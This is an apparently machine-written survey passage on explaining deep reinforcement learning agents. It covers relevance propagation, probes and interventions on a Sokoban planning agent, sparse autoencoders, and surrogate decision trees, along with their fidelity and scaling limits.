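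In Breakout, the agent entered certain groups of states in which it dug a tunnel on the left of the wall, and it left them only when the tunnel was finished. Another group consisted of states in which a bug in the emulator let the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The DQN valued these states highly, as it did when the tunnel was complete. Zahavy and colleagues take this as a sign that the network's activations reflect how the game will continue as well as what is on the screen.

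In Seaquest, the map separated states with a collected diver from states without one, but the value estimates didn't rise when a diver was on board or within reach. This is stronger evidence that the agent hadn't learned what divers are worth than the saliency map discussed earlier, which was used to claim that the agent "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

The model can also help detect a bad game before it ends. Zahavy and colleagues calculated separate transition probabilities for high-scoring and low-scoring games, and stopped a test game once its transitions looked more like those of the low-scoring ones. The games they didn't stop had an average reward 36% higher than the average for all test games in Breakout, 20% higher in Seaquest and 4.7% higher in Pacman. These gains show how well the model picks out bad games, but nobody took over the stopped games, so the experiment didn't test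 the effect of human intervention.

The groups depend on the analyst's choices. Zahavy and colleagues considered only 15 to 25 groups because they found larger models too cumbersome to analyse and smaller ones too simple. They also left out transitions with a probability below 10%. None of 10,000 models with randomly formed groups scored better than the chosen one, so the groups aren't arbitrary, but other sensible settings might give a different diagram. In a maze where the agent had to fetch a ball and return, grouping states by position mixed up the outward and return journeys. The diagram made sense only after the researchers moved the return journey to a mirror image of the maze, which they could do because they already knew the task.

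### Tracing a Q-value back to the pixels

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which produced the saliency maps in the Pac-Man study of clips, explains one output at a time. It takes a screen, the activations that the screen produces and the Q-value of one action, and gives each pixel a share of that Q-value. The calculation starts at the output and moves down one layer at a time. Under a common version, the $z^+$ rule, each unit divides its relevance among the units below it in proportion to their positive contributions:

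$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{(a_j w_{jk})^+}{\sum_i (a_i w_{ik})^+}\,R_k$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$, $w_{jk}$ is the weight from unit $j$ to unit $k$ above it, and the plus sign means that negative products count as zero. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' shares add up to the Q-value.

In *Enhancing Explainability of Deep Reinforcement Learning through Selective Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Huber, Schiller and André wanted maps that highlight less, because people tend to prefer explanations that pick out a few causes. Their argmax rule has each unit pass all its relevance to the unit in the layer below that contributed most to it.

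Suppose one unit responds to the ball, one to the paddle and one to the score display, and each has an activation of 1. Unit A, in the layer above, receives 3 from the ball unit, 1 from the paddle unit and −1 from the score unit, so its activation is 3. Unit B receives 0.5 from the paddle unit and 1.5 from the score unit, so its activation is 2. The Q-value is $2A + B = 8$, of which A contributes 6 and B contributes 2.

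The $z^+$ rule splits A's relevance of 6 between the ball and the paddle in the ratio 3 to 1, and B's relevance of 2 between the paddle and the score in the ratio 1 to 3. The argmax rule gives all of A's relevance to the ball and all of B's to the score. The last row of the table shows how the Q-value actually changes when each unit is set to zero and the network runs again.

| | Ball | Paddle | Score |
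|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, $z^+$ rule | 4.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Relevance, argmax rule | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Change in Q-value without the unit | −6 | −2.5 | +0.5 |

The argmax rule assigns no relevance to the paddle, although removing the paddle lowers the Q-value by 2.5. Both rules leave out the −1 that the score sends to A, so they count the score as evidence for the action even though removing it raises the Q-value. Relevance divides up an output, and even in a network this small, an input's relevance can differ from the effect of changing that input.

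Huber and colleagues use the argmax rule only between convolutional layers, which process an image patch by patch, and the $z^+$ rule everywhere else. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) distributes relevance in the lowest layers of Atari agents either in proportion to squared weights or equally among all inputs. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* chooses the rule based on whether the inputs can be negative. Two careful researchers could therefore get different maps from the same agent and screen.

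Saulières describes a sanity check for saliency maps. The tester replaces the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and makes a new map each time. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the agent has learned.

A map can also be sound but explain something other than what the user asked about. Some DQNs calculate a Q-value by adding the value of the state to the advantage of the action. Huber and colleagues divide the relevance between these two parts in proportion to their size. If the state is worth 9 and the advantage is 1, then 90% of the relevance passes through the state's value, which is the same for every action. The map then mostly shows why the agent expects a high return and shows very little about why it chose that action.

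### Two concepts in a Sokoban agent

A linear probe takes activations from many states, along with a label for each state, and learns one list of weights $w_k$ for each possible label. For new activations $g$, it calculates a score $w_k \cdot g$ for each label and predicts the label with the highest score. The researcher can then compare these predictions with the true labels.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the agent may never use it. A probe could tell from the warehouse robot's activations whether an obstacle was near, just because the lamp is lit whenever an obstacle is near. To find out whether the agent uses a concept, a researcher has to change the activations that represent it and run the agent again.

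Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used both techniques to find out whether an agent really plans or has learned a complicated set of habits that looks like planning. Their agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent was model-free, meaning nobody had given it a model of how moves change the board. It still behaved as if it planned, and solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute.

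By their definition, an agent plans if it forms a sequence of future actions, evaluates it by predicting the consequences, and lets it influence what it does. They guessed that a Sokoban agent would do this square by square, and looked for two concepts:

- *Agent approach direction*: from which direction the agent will next step onto this square, or "never" if it won't.
- *Box push direction*: in which direction the agent will next push a box off this square, or "never".

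The labels are based on where the agent went in the rest of the episode. The agent's memory has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board. Each of the main probes took the 32 numbers for one square in one layer as input and predicted one of five labels, so it had only 160 weights. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others.

Plain accuracy would be misleading because most squares have the label "never". If 90% of squares had that label, a probe that always predicted it would be 90% accurate. The researchers therefore used the macro F1 score, which gives all five labels equal weight. The same probe would score only about 0.19 out of 1. For both concepts, the probes did far better than ones trained on the board itself. Had the two performed equally well, the probes could have been solving part of the puzzle themselves. Adding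 the memory of the surrounding squares helped very little, so the agent apparently stores each square's information at that square.

### Reading and changing the agent's plan

Bush and colleagues read the agent's plans by applying the probes to every square and drawing an arrow wherever the prediction wasn't "never". The arrows usually joined into paths from boxes to targets, though some plans had gaps. In some examples, several paths grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, which computer scientists call bidirectional search. In others, the agent dropped a blocked path and formed a longer one.

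These examples are suggestive, but the researchers chose them. In a broader test, they kept the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes. The network runs three rounds of computation per step, so this gave it 15 extra rounds before it had to act. The probes' predictions of what the agent would later do improved over those rounds, as they should if the agent was refining a plan.

Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. To change its plan, they added a probe's weights for a label to the agent's memory of a square:

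$$g' = g + w_k$$

They added the weights for "never" on squares along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They did not change the board. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The two routes were for the agent in one set of levels and for a box in the other. As a control, they repeated the experiment with random weights of similar size.

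| Whose route | Layer changed | Success with the probe's weights | Success with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Agent | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Agent | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Box | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Box | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe's weights did better than random weights in every case, but the results for random weights varied widely. For the agent's route in layer 1, their standard deviation was 32.7 percentage points, so some random changes must have diverted the agent quite often. Part of the effect may therefore come from any disturbance to the short route. The box results for layer 3 are the most convincing because random changes there almost never worked. Each set had 200 levels, but these were rotated and reflected versions of only 25 designs.

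Bush and colleagues also show examples in which the arrows moved to the long route after the change, which suggests that the agent formed a new plan and wasn't just nudged at each step. They also found that the concepts appeared during training at about the same time as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computation, but this is weaker evidence because many abilities improve together as an agent trains. They found signs of planning in another type of network and in another game, but leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

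### Why a surrogate couldn't support the same claim

A decision tree that copied all the agent's moves would be equally consistent with an agent that plans and one that follows a collection of habits. Editing the tree wouldn't help distinguish them, because the edit wouldn't affect the agent. Bush and colleagues changed the agent's own memory and kept the board the same, so any difference in behaviour must have come from that change.

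Interventions can distinguish between mechanisms even when they choose the same action in every state, as the cart-pole formula and the lookup table described earlier do. If a researcher overwrites the formula's result with a positive number, the agent that uses the formula pushes right whatever the state of the pole. The researcher can't do the same to the agent that uses the table, because it has no such number to overwrite.

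Interventions also have limits, because adding weights to the memory can create combinations of activations that never occur in normal play. A successful intervention shows that the agent can be steered through a concept, but leaves some doubt about how much the agent normally relies on it. Removing the information is a better test of that reliance.

### From probes to single channels and weights

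In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read an agent's plan directly from its memory, without a probe. The agent had the same design and was trained on 10-by-10 boards. Its memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. The researchers inspected the channels one at a time and found 59 "path channels" that stored the future route of a box or the agent. For example, a high number at a square in a "right" channel means a box there will go right.

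They then erased what the path channels had stored from earlier steps, but let the network recalculate the channels from the latest observation. The share of levels that the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference. This is good evidence that the agent relies on its stored plans in ordinary play.

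The researchers also changed the channels to make the agent take a different next action, and compared the results with those from probes. For box movements, they succeeded in 86.3% of cases with the channels and 82.5% with the probes. For agent movements, they succeeded in 53.2% and 20.7%. The probes predicted the agent's moves well, but Taufeeque and colleagues explain that they gave weight both to path channels and to channels that merely varied along with them. Changing the channels that hold the next action just before the agent takes it had the highest success rate, 99.7%, but this reveals little about how the agent plans.

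Knowing the channels also let the researchers work out from the weights how the network builds a path. In simplified form, suppose the agent has to push a box right from column 2 to a target in column 6, which takes pushes in columns 2, 3, 4 and 5. The network first activates the "right" channel at both ends of the path, in columns 2 and 5. Weights that the researchers call plan extension kernels then spread the activation forwards to column 3 and backwards to column 4, which completes the path. If a wall blocks column 4, the activation there is negative. The same weights spread the negative value back along the path, which erases the path and lets another route replace it. When two routes compete, the channels for different directions suppress each other until one dominates.

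The researchers tested predictions from this account. When they set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero in a level with two equally good routes, both plans stayed active. When they multiplied the plan extension weights by 1.4 so that longer paths would hold together, the agent solved a 40-by-40 level, though it had trained only on much smaller boards. They also found that the agent prefers short routes because short paths join up sooner, and they used this finding to make it take the longer of two routes.

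Taufeeque and colleagues call the agent a "mesa-optimizer", a trained system that pursues a goal through its own reasoning. There is strong evidence that the agent builds and compares paths, but less direct evidence that it has learned a goal. The researchers argue that the path channels resemble a Q-value, but the activations don't decrease for longer paths, even though every step reduces the agent's reward by 0.1.

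### Sparse autoencoders for games and robots

The Sokoban agent is unusual in having so many channels with a clear meaning. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains why such channels are rare in robot policies that take camera images and written instructions. These policies represent far more quantities than a layer has units, so each unit mixes several quantities, and a single quantity, such as the gripper's action, is spread over several units.

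A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this mixing. It is a second network that takes a layer's activations and describes them as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), which studies policies of the same kind, calculates

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{TopK}(z) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

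where $h$ is the list of activations. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and TopK keeps only the largest $K$ numbers. The autoencoder learns weights $W$ and offsets $b$ that make the reconstruction $\hat h$ resemble $h$. This one has 2,048 features and keeps at most 64 of them at a time, about 3%. The researchers trained it on 500 attempts at robot tasks, to look for features that go with success or failure.

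The preference for few features can lead to the wrong description. Suppose a layer has two units, and the autoencoder has learned three features: "gripper closing" is the direction (1, 0), "object lifted" is (0, 1), and "near the table edge" is (0.6, 0.8). The activations (1.2, 1.6) could be 1.2 of the first plus 1.6 of the second, or 2 of the third alone. An autoencoder limited to one feature will use "near the table edge", which reconstructs the activations perfectly but is a false description if the gripper is closing on a lifted object in the middle of the table.

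Features that correlate with failure also need checking. With 2,048 features, about 100 would pass a 5% significance test by chance even if none were related to failure. A researcher can rule out most of these by testing them on new attempts. But a feature that reliably correlates with failure could still be a result of it. For example, the feature might respond to the sight of an object that the robot has already dropped. Switching the feature off and seeing whether the robot succeeds more often would help to show whether it is a cause.

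Some researchers build a link to behaviour into the autoencoder itself. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies agents that play the Game of Hidden Rules (GOHR), and trains the autoencoder to minimise

$$\lVert \hat h - h\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert z\rVert_1 + \alpha\,\lVert \hat\ell - \ell\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises active features. In the third, $\ell$ is the agent's list of action scores and $\hat\ell$ is a linear prediction of it from the features, with $\alpha = 0.1$. This term favours features that are relevant to what the agent does. A match between a feature and an action is therefore partly a product of the training, and is weak evidence on its own that the agent uses the feature.

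### Approximations that can be tested on the agent

The SAMDP illustrates Vouros's point that distillation, too, yields only approximations. Zahavy and colleagues explain that one group may contain several kinds of state in which the agent uses different skills. If the agent always goes left in 60 of a group's states and always goes right in the other 40, the diagram shows a random choice with a 60% chance of left and a 40% chance of right, although the agent never chooses at random.

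The account of the Sokoban agent is approximate too. Taufeeque and colleagues call it a partial reverse-engineering, and they found no clear meaning for 21 of the 96 channels. The simple pattern in the plan extension kernels is idealised, and many of the actual kernels are shifted or cover an extra square or two. They found similar channels and kernels in four other separately trained agents, so the account applies beyond one network, but it could still be wrong in details that matter on some boards.

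Zahavy and colleagues tested the SAMDP by comparing its values with the DQN's and its recommended skills with those in high-scoring games. These tests compared outputs, much as a fidelity score does, even though the diagram came from the agent's activations. Taufeeque and colleagues could instead change the channels and weights that their account describes and see whether the agent did what the account predicted. This kind of test sets their account apart from a surrogate, but it can still miss a mechanism that operates only in untested levels.

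## Whether either family scales to complex tasks

Most of the agents explained so far balance a pole, play an Atari game or push boxes around a small grid. A surrogate for a harder task still has to match the agent's choices, stay small enough for a person to read and, if somebody wants to deploy it, earn a similar return. A bigger tree usually does better on fidelity and return but is harder to read, so scaling depends largely on how quickly the necessary size grows as tasks get harder.

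In the worst case, the size of a surrogate tree grows exponentially with the number of features. If the tree has to cut every feature into ten intervals, it needs $10^4$ leaves for cart-pole's four features and $10^{17}$ for a simulated walking robot's 17. Trees for real policies need far fewer leaves, because an agent visits only a small part of the state space and often responds to only a few features at a time. The size depends on how complicated the agent's behaviour is, and researchers usually have to fit a surrogate to find out how large it must be.

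### A ship that docks itself

In *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022) copied a PPO agent that docks a simulated ship in Trondheim harbour. The state has nine numbers, such as the distance to the berth, the ship's speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle. The agent sets the force of three thrusters and the angle of two of them, which makes five continuous controls. The copy is a tree with five linear equations in each leaf, one per control.

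A tree was fitted to randomly sampled states and then used to steer the ship. States from the episodes in which it crashed were added to the training data. The best tree had 681 leaves. Over 1,000 episodes, its average error was between 7.6% and 9.3% of each control's range, which is about 17 degrees for one of the thruster angles. When the tree steered the ship, it crashed about 3% more often than the agent.

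The tree therefore does fairly well on fidelity and return, but it is far too large to read in full. Each equation has nine coefficients and a constant, so the leaves contain 34,050 numbers, about a fifth as many as the 166,405 in the agent's network. Gjærum and colleagues concede that nobody could work through the whole tree by hand, though a person can follow a single path.

They use the tree to explain one action at a time. It runs alongside the network and gives each feature $x_j$ a share of the credit, based on its coefficient $w_j$ in the current leaf:

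$$I_j = \frac{w_j x_j}{\sum_k |w_k x_k|}$$

If the distance to the berth contributes 6 to a thruster's force, speed contributes −3 and heading contributes 1, their shares are 60%, −30% and 10%. These shares ignore the splits that led to the leaf. A ship's state might reach this leaf only because an obstacle is close, and the obstacle's share could still be zero.

The tree and the agent differed most in episodes in which the agent failed, which are the ones an investigator would most want explained. Gjærum and colleagues suggest alerting a human overseer when the two differ widely, which could be useful even if the tree's explanations are unreliable then.

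In a follow-up paper, *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022) made the trees smaller by having the program split first on the ship's position relative to the berth, then on obstacles, and then on speed. The two best trees had 100 and 312 leaves, compared with 467 for a tree built without this order. The order also cut the time to build a 50-leaf tree from 171 seconds to 118.

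The engineers chose the tree's order to match how guidance systems work. If a reader concludes from the top of the tree that the agent considers position first, that conclusion reflects the engineers' assumption, which may or may not be true of the network.

### Turning pixels into symbols

A tree over raw pixels would be unreadable, so researchers usually convert images into objects first. Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021) automate this step in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*. Their program treats the most common colour on the screen as the background and groups neighbouring pixels of the same colour into "sprites", such as a ball or a paddle. It records each sprite's position and calculates its velocity from successive frames. An ordinary decision tree then learns to predict the agent's action from these features.

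Sieusahai and Guzdial tested trees on 13 Atari games, and fidelity ranged from 74% in Boxing to 99% in Kung Fu Master. An Atari game without random events plays out identically if the agent acts identically, so some test states may be almost the same as training states. They also used "sticky actions", where the game repeats the previous action a quarter of the time regardless of what the agent chooses. Fidelity was then lower in 12 of the 13 games, and in Seaquest it fell from 93% to 66%.

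They didn't report the size of the trees or use them to play. They used the default settings of a standard tree-fitting program, which put no limit on depth, so the trees may be very large. They also didn't test the trees with people, and they say it is uncertain whether people would find them interpretable in practice.

Sieusahai and Guzdial checked whether the agents relied on the same sprites as the surrogate. They took the sprites that mattered most to the surrogate's prediction, replaced their values with values from other recorded states, and gave the altered states to the agent. On average, the agent changed its action 72% of the time. This is better evidence than fidelity alone because the test queries the agent, but they did not compare these changes with changes to unimportant sprites. An agent that often has several equally good actions might switch after almost any change.

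The results also don't follow fidelity. The agent changed its action 86% of the time in Boxing, where the tree had the lowest fidelity, but only 41% of the time in Asterix, where fidelity was 96%.

A surrogate that starts from symbols can't explain how the agent perceives the screen. Suppose a network often fails to detect the ball when it passes in front of bricks of a similar colour. The tree receives the ball's exact position in every frame, so it can show that the agent behaves oddly when the ball is in certain places, but not that the network failed to detect it. The program that converts the screen into symbols can also introduce false objects. In Breakout, it treats the ball and paddle as a single new sprite whenever they touch, because they have the same colour.

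ProtoX avoids this conversion by comparing whole screens. It is also the most compact surrogate of a game-playing agent described here, with 17 prototypes for one level of Super Mario and 12 for another.

### When the features contain the solution

Good features can make a task much easier for a surrogate. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a tree with at most seven levels balanced an inverted pendulum for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 episodes, just as the network did. Besides the four numbers in the state, the tree received a feature called "pole urgency":

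$$P = \theta + K_d\,\dot\theta$$

If $K_d$ is one third, testing whether $P$ is above zero is the same as testing whether $3\theta + \dot\theta > 0$, the hand-written rule that already solves cart-pole. The designers gave the tree most of the solution, so its success is weak evidence about tasks for which nobody knows such a formula. The study's figures also need checking, because it reports that the pole swings about 0.5 radians either way, although an episode should end at 0.209 radians.

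Farooq and Iqbal's drone trees also depended on hand-made features. Distances and other spatial features accounted for a little over half of the gain in fidelity, and features for messages and the state of the task accounted for the rest. With these features, increasing the depth from 15 to 20 levels raised the number of internal nodes from about 1,800 to 4,200, but raised fidelity by only 0.4 percentage points.

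### Longer episodes, memory and teams

A surrogate must be more accurate to match the agent over longer episodes. If disagreements are independent, the surrogate needs 99.65% fidelity for an even chance of matching the agent at every step of a 200-step episode, and 99.93% for a 1,000-step episode.

A tree given only the current observation can't copy an agent with memory. One remedy is to include earlier observations, but ten observations of 14 numbers each make 140 inputs. The tree might then split on a velocity from seven steps ago, and a reader would have to guess why that moment mattered.

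Small errors add up across a team. Farooq and Iqbal report a per-drone fidelity of 98.2% for teams of three and 96.8% for teams of seven. If the errors are independent, all three trees match their networks in about 95% of steps ($0.982^3$), but all seven do so in only about 80% ($0.968^7$). A reader also has to study seven trees instead of three and understand how the drones affect each other.

### Pruning a large tree

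Another approach is to start with a large tree and cut it down. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, a study still under revision, recorded the choices of trained agents and fitted trees with up to 1,024 leaves. They used the tree-extraction method from *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*. These are six of their ten results before pruning:

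| Task | Numbers in the state | Agent's return | Tree's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | 488 |
| Mountain car | 2 | −101 | −102 |
| Lunar lander, discrete actions | 8 | 149 | 233 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 355 | 355 |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker | 17 | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees performed nearly as well as the agents on the simpler tasks but earned only 56% of the agent's return on the half-cheetah and 46% on the walker. Continuous actions can't fully explain this gap, because the swimmer also has them and its tree lost no return. On the lunar lander, the tree did much better than the agent, so it must have acted differently in some important states.

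Ringer and Tokic compared three ways of pruning. One limits the tree's depth, and another turns a node into a leaf once a single action dominates there. The third, which they found best on most tasks, uses the tree's behaviour:

1. Run the tree, and count how often it visits each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes, and merge neighbouring leaves that have the same action.
3. Run the smaller tree, and keep it if its return is high enough.
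4. If the return is too low, split the batch in half and try each half separately.
5. Repeat until no more nodes can go.

The minimum return for each step is

$$R_{\min} = \min\big(\max(R_{\text{prev}} - \Delta,\ \Phi),\ R_0 - \Delta\big)$$

where $R_0$ is the original tree's return, $R_{\text{prev}}$ is the return after the previous step, $\Delta$ is the largest drop allowed in one step, and $\Phi$ is a fixed floor. If a tree starts at 500, with $\Delta = 25$ and $\Phi = 400$, the first pruned tree has to earn at least 475. If it earns 480, the next one needs 455, and no tree may fall below 400.

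On cart-pole, one late step reduced the tree from eight leaves to six without hurting its performance. The first tree had been far larger than it needed to be, since Vos and Verwer's four-leaf tree comes close to the best possible return. For the lunar lander with continuous actions, the trade-off was less orderly:

| Leaves | Return | Share of the agent's return |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 90% |
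| 654 | 219.0 | 83% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62% |
| 116 | 137.9 | 52% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70% |

The tree with 32 leaves did better than the tree with 126. Pruning may have removed harmful branches, but some of the difference may be chance, because the returns varied widely, with standard deviations between 91 and 164 for these six trees.

This procedure never checks whether the pruned tree still agrees with the agent. It tries removing rarely visited branches first, and keeps a branch for an unusual situation only if removing it lowers the return enough in the test runs. A pruned tree may therefore be a good small controller but omit the agent's behaviour in rare emergencies.

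A test based on the agent's own values could preserve fidelity better. According to *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, pruning a U-tree after fitting it brought its Q-values closer to the agent's. Pruning it while it was growing had little effect or mixed results.

### Measuring readability without readers

Ringer and Tokic measure readability by the number of leaves in the tree. They concede that a larger tree could be easier to understand than a smaller one if its features are clearer, and they leave user studies to future work.

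Kohler and colleagues needed a measure that also works for surrogates other than trees. They rewrote each of their roughly 40,000 students as a simple Python program, then measured the program's size in bytes and how long it takes to choose an action. They wrote out every operation because a single line of code can multiply two large tables of numbers, which would make a network look deceptively short.

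Program size and running time measure different kinds of effort. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves is a long program, but it needs only ten comparisons to choose an action. A person could therefore check one decision quickly without knowing what the rest of the tree does. This makes program size more relevant to a global explanation, and running time to a local one.

Kohler and colleagues found that no type of surrogate gives the best trade-off between readability and return on every task. On some tasks, a simpler surrogate earned a higher return. None of the surrogates solved the Atari game Seaquest, even though they received 180 numbers describing the objects on the screen instead of raw pixels.

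No people tested the programs, but Kohler and colleagues argue that their measures lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies. This supports using the measures to compare types of surrogate, but it doesn't show how large a program, in bytes, a person can understand. The measures also don't account for what the features mean, and a short program is of little use to a reader who doesn't know what feature 112 is.

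### What the cases have in common

| Task | Input to the surrogate | Surrogate | Match with the agent | Return or success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum (*Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*) | 4 numbers and a hand-made feature | Tree with at most 7 levels | Shown only as a plot | Same as the agent |
| Docking (Gjærum and colleagues) | 9 numbers | 681 leaves with linear equations | Average error of 8–9% | About 3% more crashes |
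| 13 Atari games (Sieusahai and Guzdial) | Sprites | Tree of unreported size | 74–99%, or 66–92% with sticky actions | Not reported |
| Two Super Mario levels (Ragodos and colleagues) | Screens | 17 and 12 prototypes | 93% and 95% | Not reported |
| Half-cheetah (Ringer and Tokic) | 17 numbers | Up to 1,024 leaves | Not reported | 56% of the agent's |
| Half-cheetah (Bastani and colleagues) | 17 numbers | About 4,900 leaves | Not reported | 96% of the agent's |

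Only the docking study reports size, fidelity and performance together. The Atari and Mario studies measured fidelity but didn't test the surrogate at playing the game, while the half-cheetah studies tested the surrogate on the task but didn't measure fidelity. This makes it hard to tell whether any surrogate for a complex task is small enough to read, faithful to the agent and good at the task. The docking tree comes closest, but it is too large to read.

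The half-cheetah results are the best evidence that keeping the return requires a large tree, but the two studies differ in more than tree size. Ringer and Tokic's agent was more than twice as good as the one Bastani and colleagues copied, and may have been harder to imitate. Ringer and Tokic also trained their tree on the agent's choices without DAgger's corrections, which Kohler and colleagues found works less well on simulated robots. A better training method might close some of the gap without a larger tree.

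Researchers have measured a large performance loss for trees of limited size on simulated robots. They have not shown that every readable surrogate must fail on such tasks, since a different kind of surrogate or better features might greatly reduce that loss. The drone and pendulum results suggest that features matter a lot, but somebody has to invent them for each new task.

### The cost of working on the agent directly

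Methods that work directly on the agent usually don't need a copy of it, which could become inaccurate as tasks get more complex. A saliency score, for example, measures how the agent itself responds, however large its network is. But each result covers only a small part of what the agent does, and covering more takes more computation or human work.

The blur method of Greydanus and colleagues takes about 256 queries per frame, so mapping every frame of a 10,000-frame game takes about 2.56 million queries. A computer can do that, but a person can't study 10,000 maps. Sieusahai and Guzdial cite this need for frame-by-frame inspection as a reason to use a surrogate instead. Strategy summaries reduce the number of frames to study, but they may leave out important ones.

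Exact Shapley values become impractical to compute sooner. The docking agent's nine inputs have 512 combinations of known and unknown features, while 180 inputs have about $1.5 \times 10^{54}$. Researchers can estimate the values from a sample of combinations, but Gjærum and colleagues still regard SHAP as computationally very demanding. Their tree takes a long time to build but then explains each action almost instantly, which matters because a ship's operator needs an explanation within moments. On this point, the surrogate scales better than the direct method.

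Studying a network's internal parts takes mostly human time, and such studies seldom report how much. Researchers inspected 96 channels in the Sokoban agent one by one. At ten minutes each, that would take 16 hours. A network with a million units would take about 167,000 hours at the same rate, or more than 80 years of full-time work. Software can suggest labels for many units, but somebody still has to test whether changing a unit has the predicted effect.

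Analyzing a network's internal parts also requires its weights, and each analysis covers only one network. If a developer retrains an agent every month, a program can fit a new surrogate automatically, though people have to read it again. Repeating the internal analysis may take much more work. The Sokoban researchers found similar channels in four other agents, but those agents shared a design and a task. It is largely unknown how well such findings carry over between very different networks.

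### Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or part of a word. Nobody appears to have published a readable surrogate for the whole policy of such a model. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 to put a decision tree into words, but the tree described a simpler agent, not GPT-4.

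The main difficulty is choosing features. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, and a split such as "the 17th token is *the*" means almost nothing. A useful tree would need features such as "the user is asking for medical advice". Another model would probably have to detect these features, so the tree would not explain how the language model understands the request, just as the Atari trees do not explain how an agent sees the ball.

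A surrogate for one narrow behaviour is more realistic. For example, researchers could label requests by topic and level of detail, then fit a small decision tree that predicts whether the model will refuse. They could test the tree by rewording requests and querying the model again. The tree might be accurate and readable, but it would describe only refusals, and only as far as the labels capture what the model responds to.

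Methods that work directly on the model carry over more easily to language models. Researchers already train probes and sparse autoencoders on these models' activations. They can also remove one word from a prompt and measure how the probability of the model's answer changes. For a 1,000-word prompt, removing each word in turn takes 1,000 queries, which is manageable, but it misses pairs of words where either one alone is enough to support the answer. Testing every pair would take 499,500 queries.

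These methods can explain what a language model does with a particular text without explaining what it learned from reinforcement learning. The model has usually been trained to predict large amounts of text first, and a feature in its activations may come from that earlier training. To find out, researchers would have to compare the network before and after reinforcement learning and test whether the differences cause the change in behaviour.
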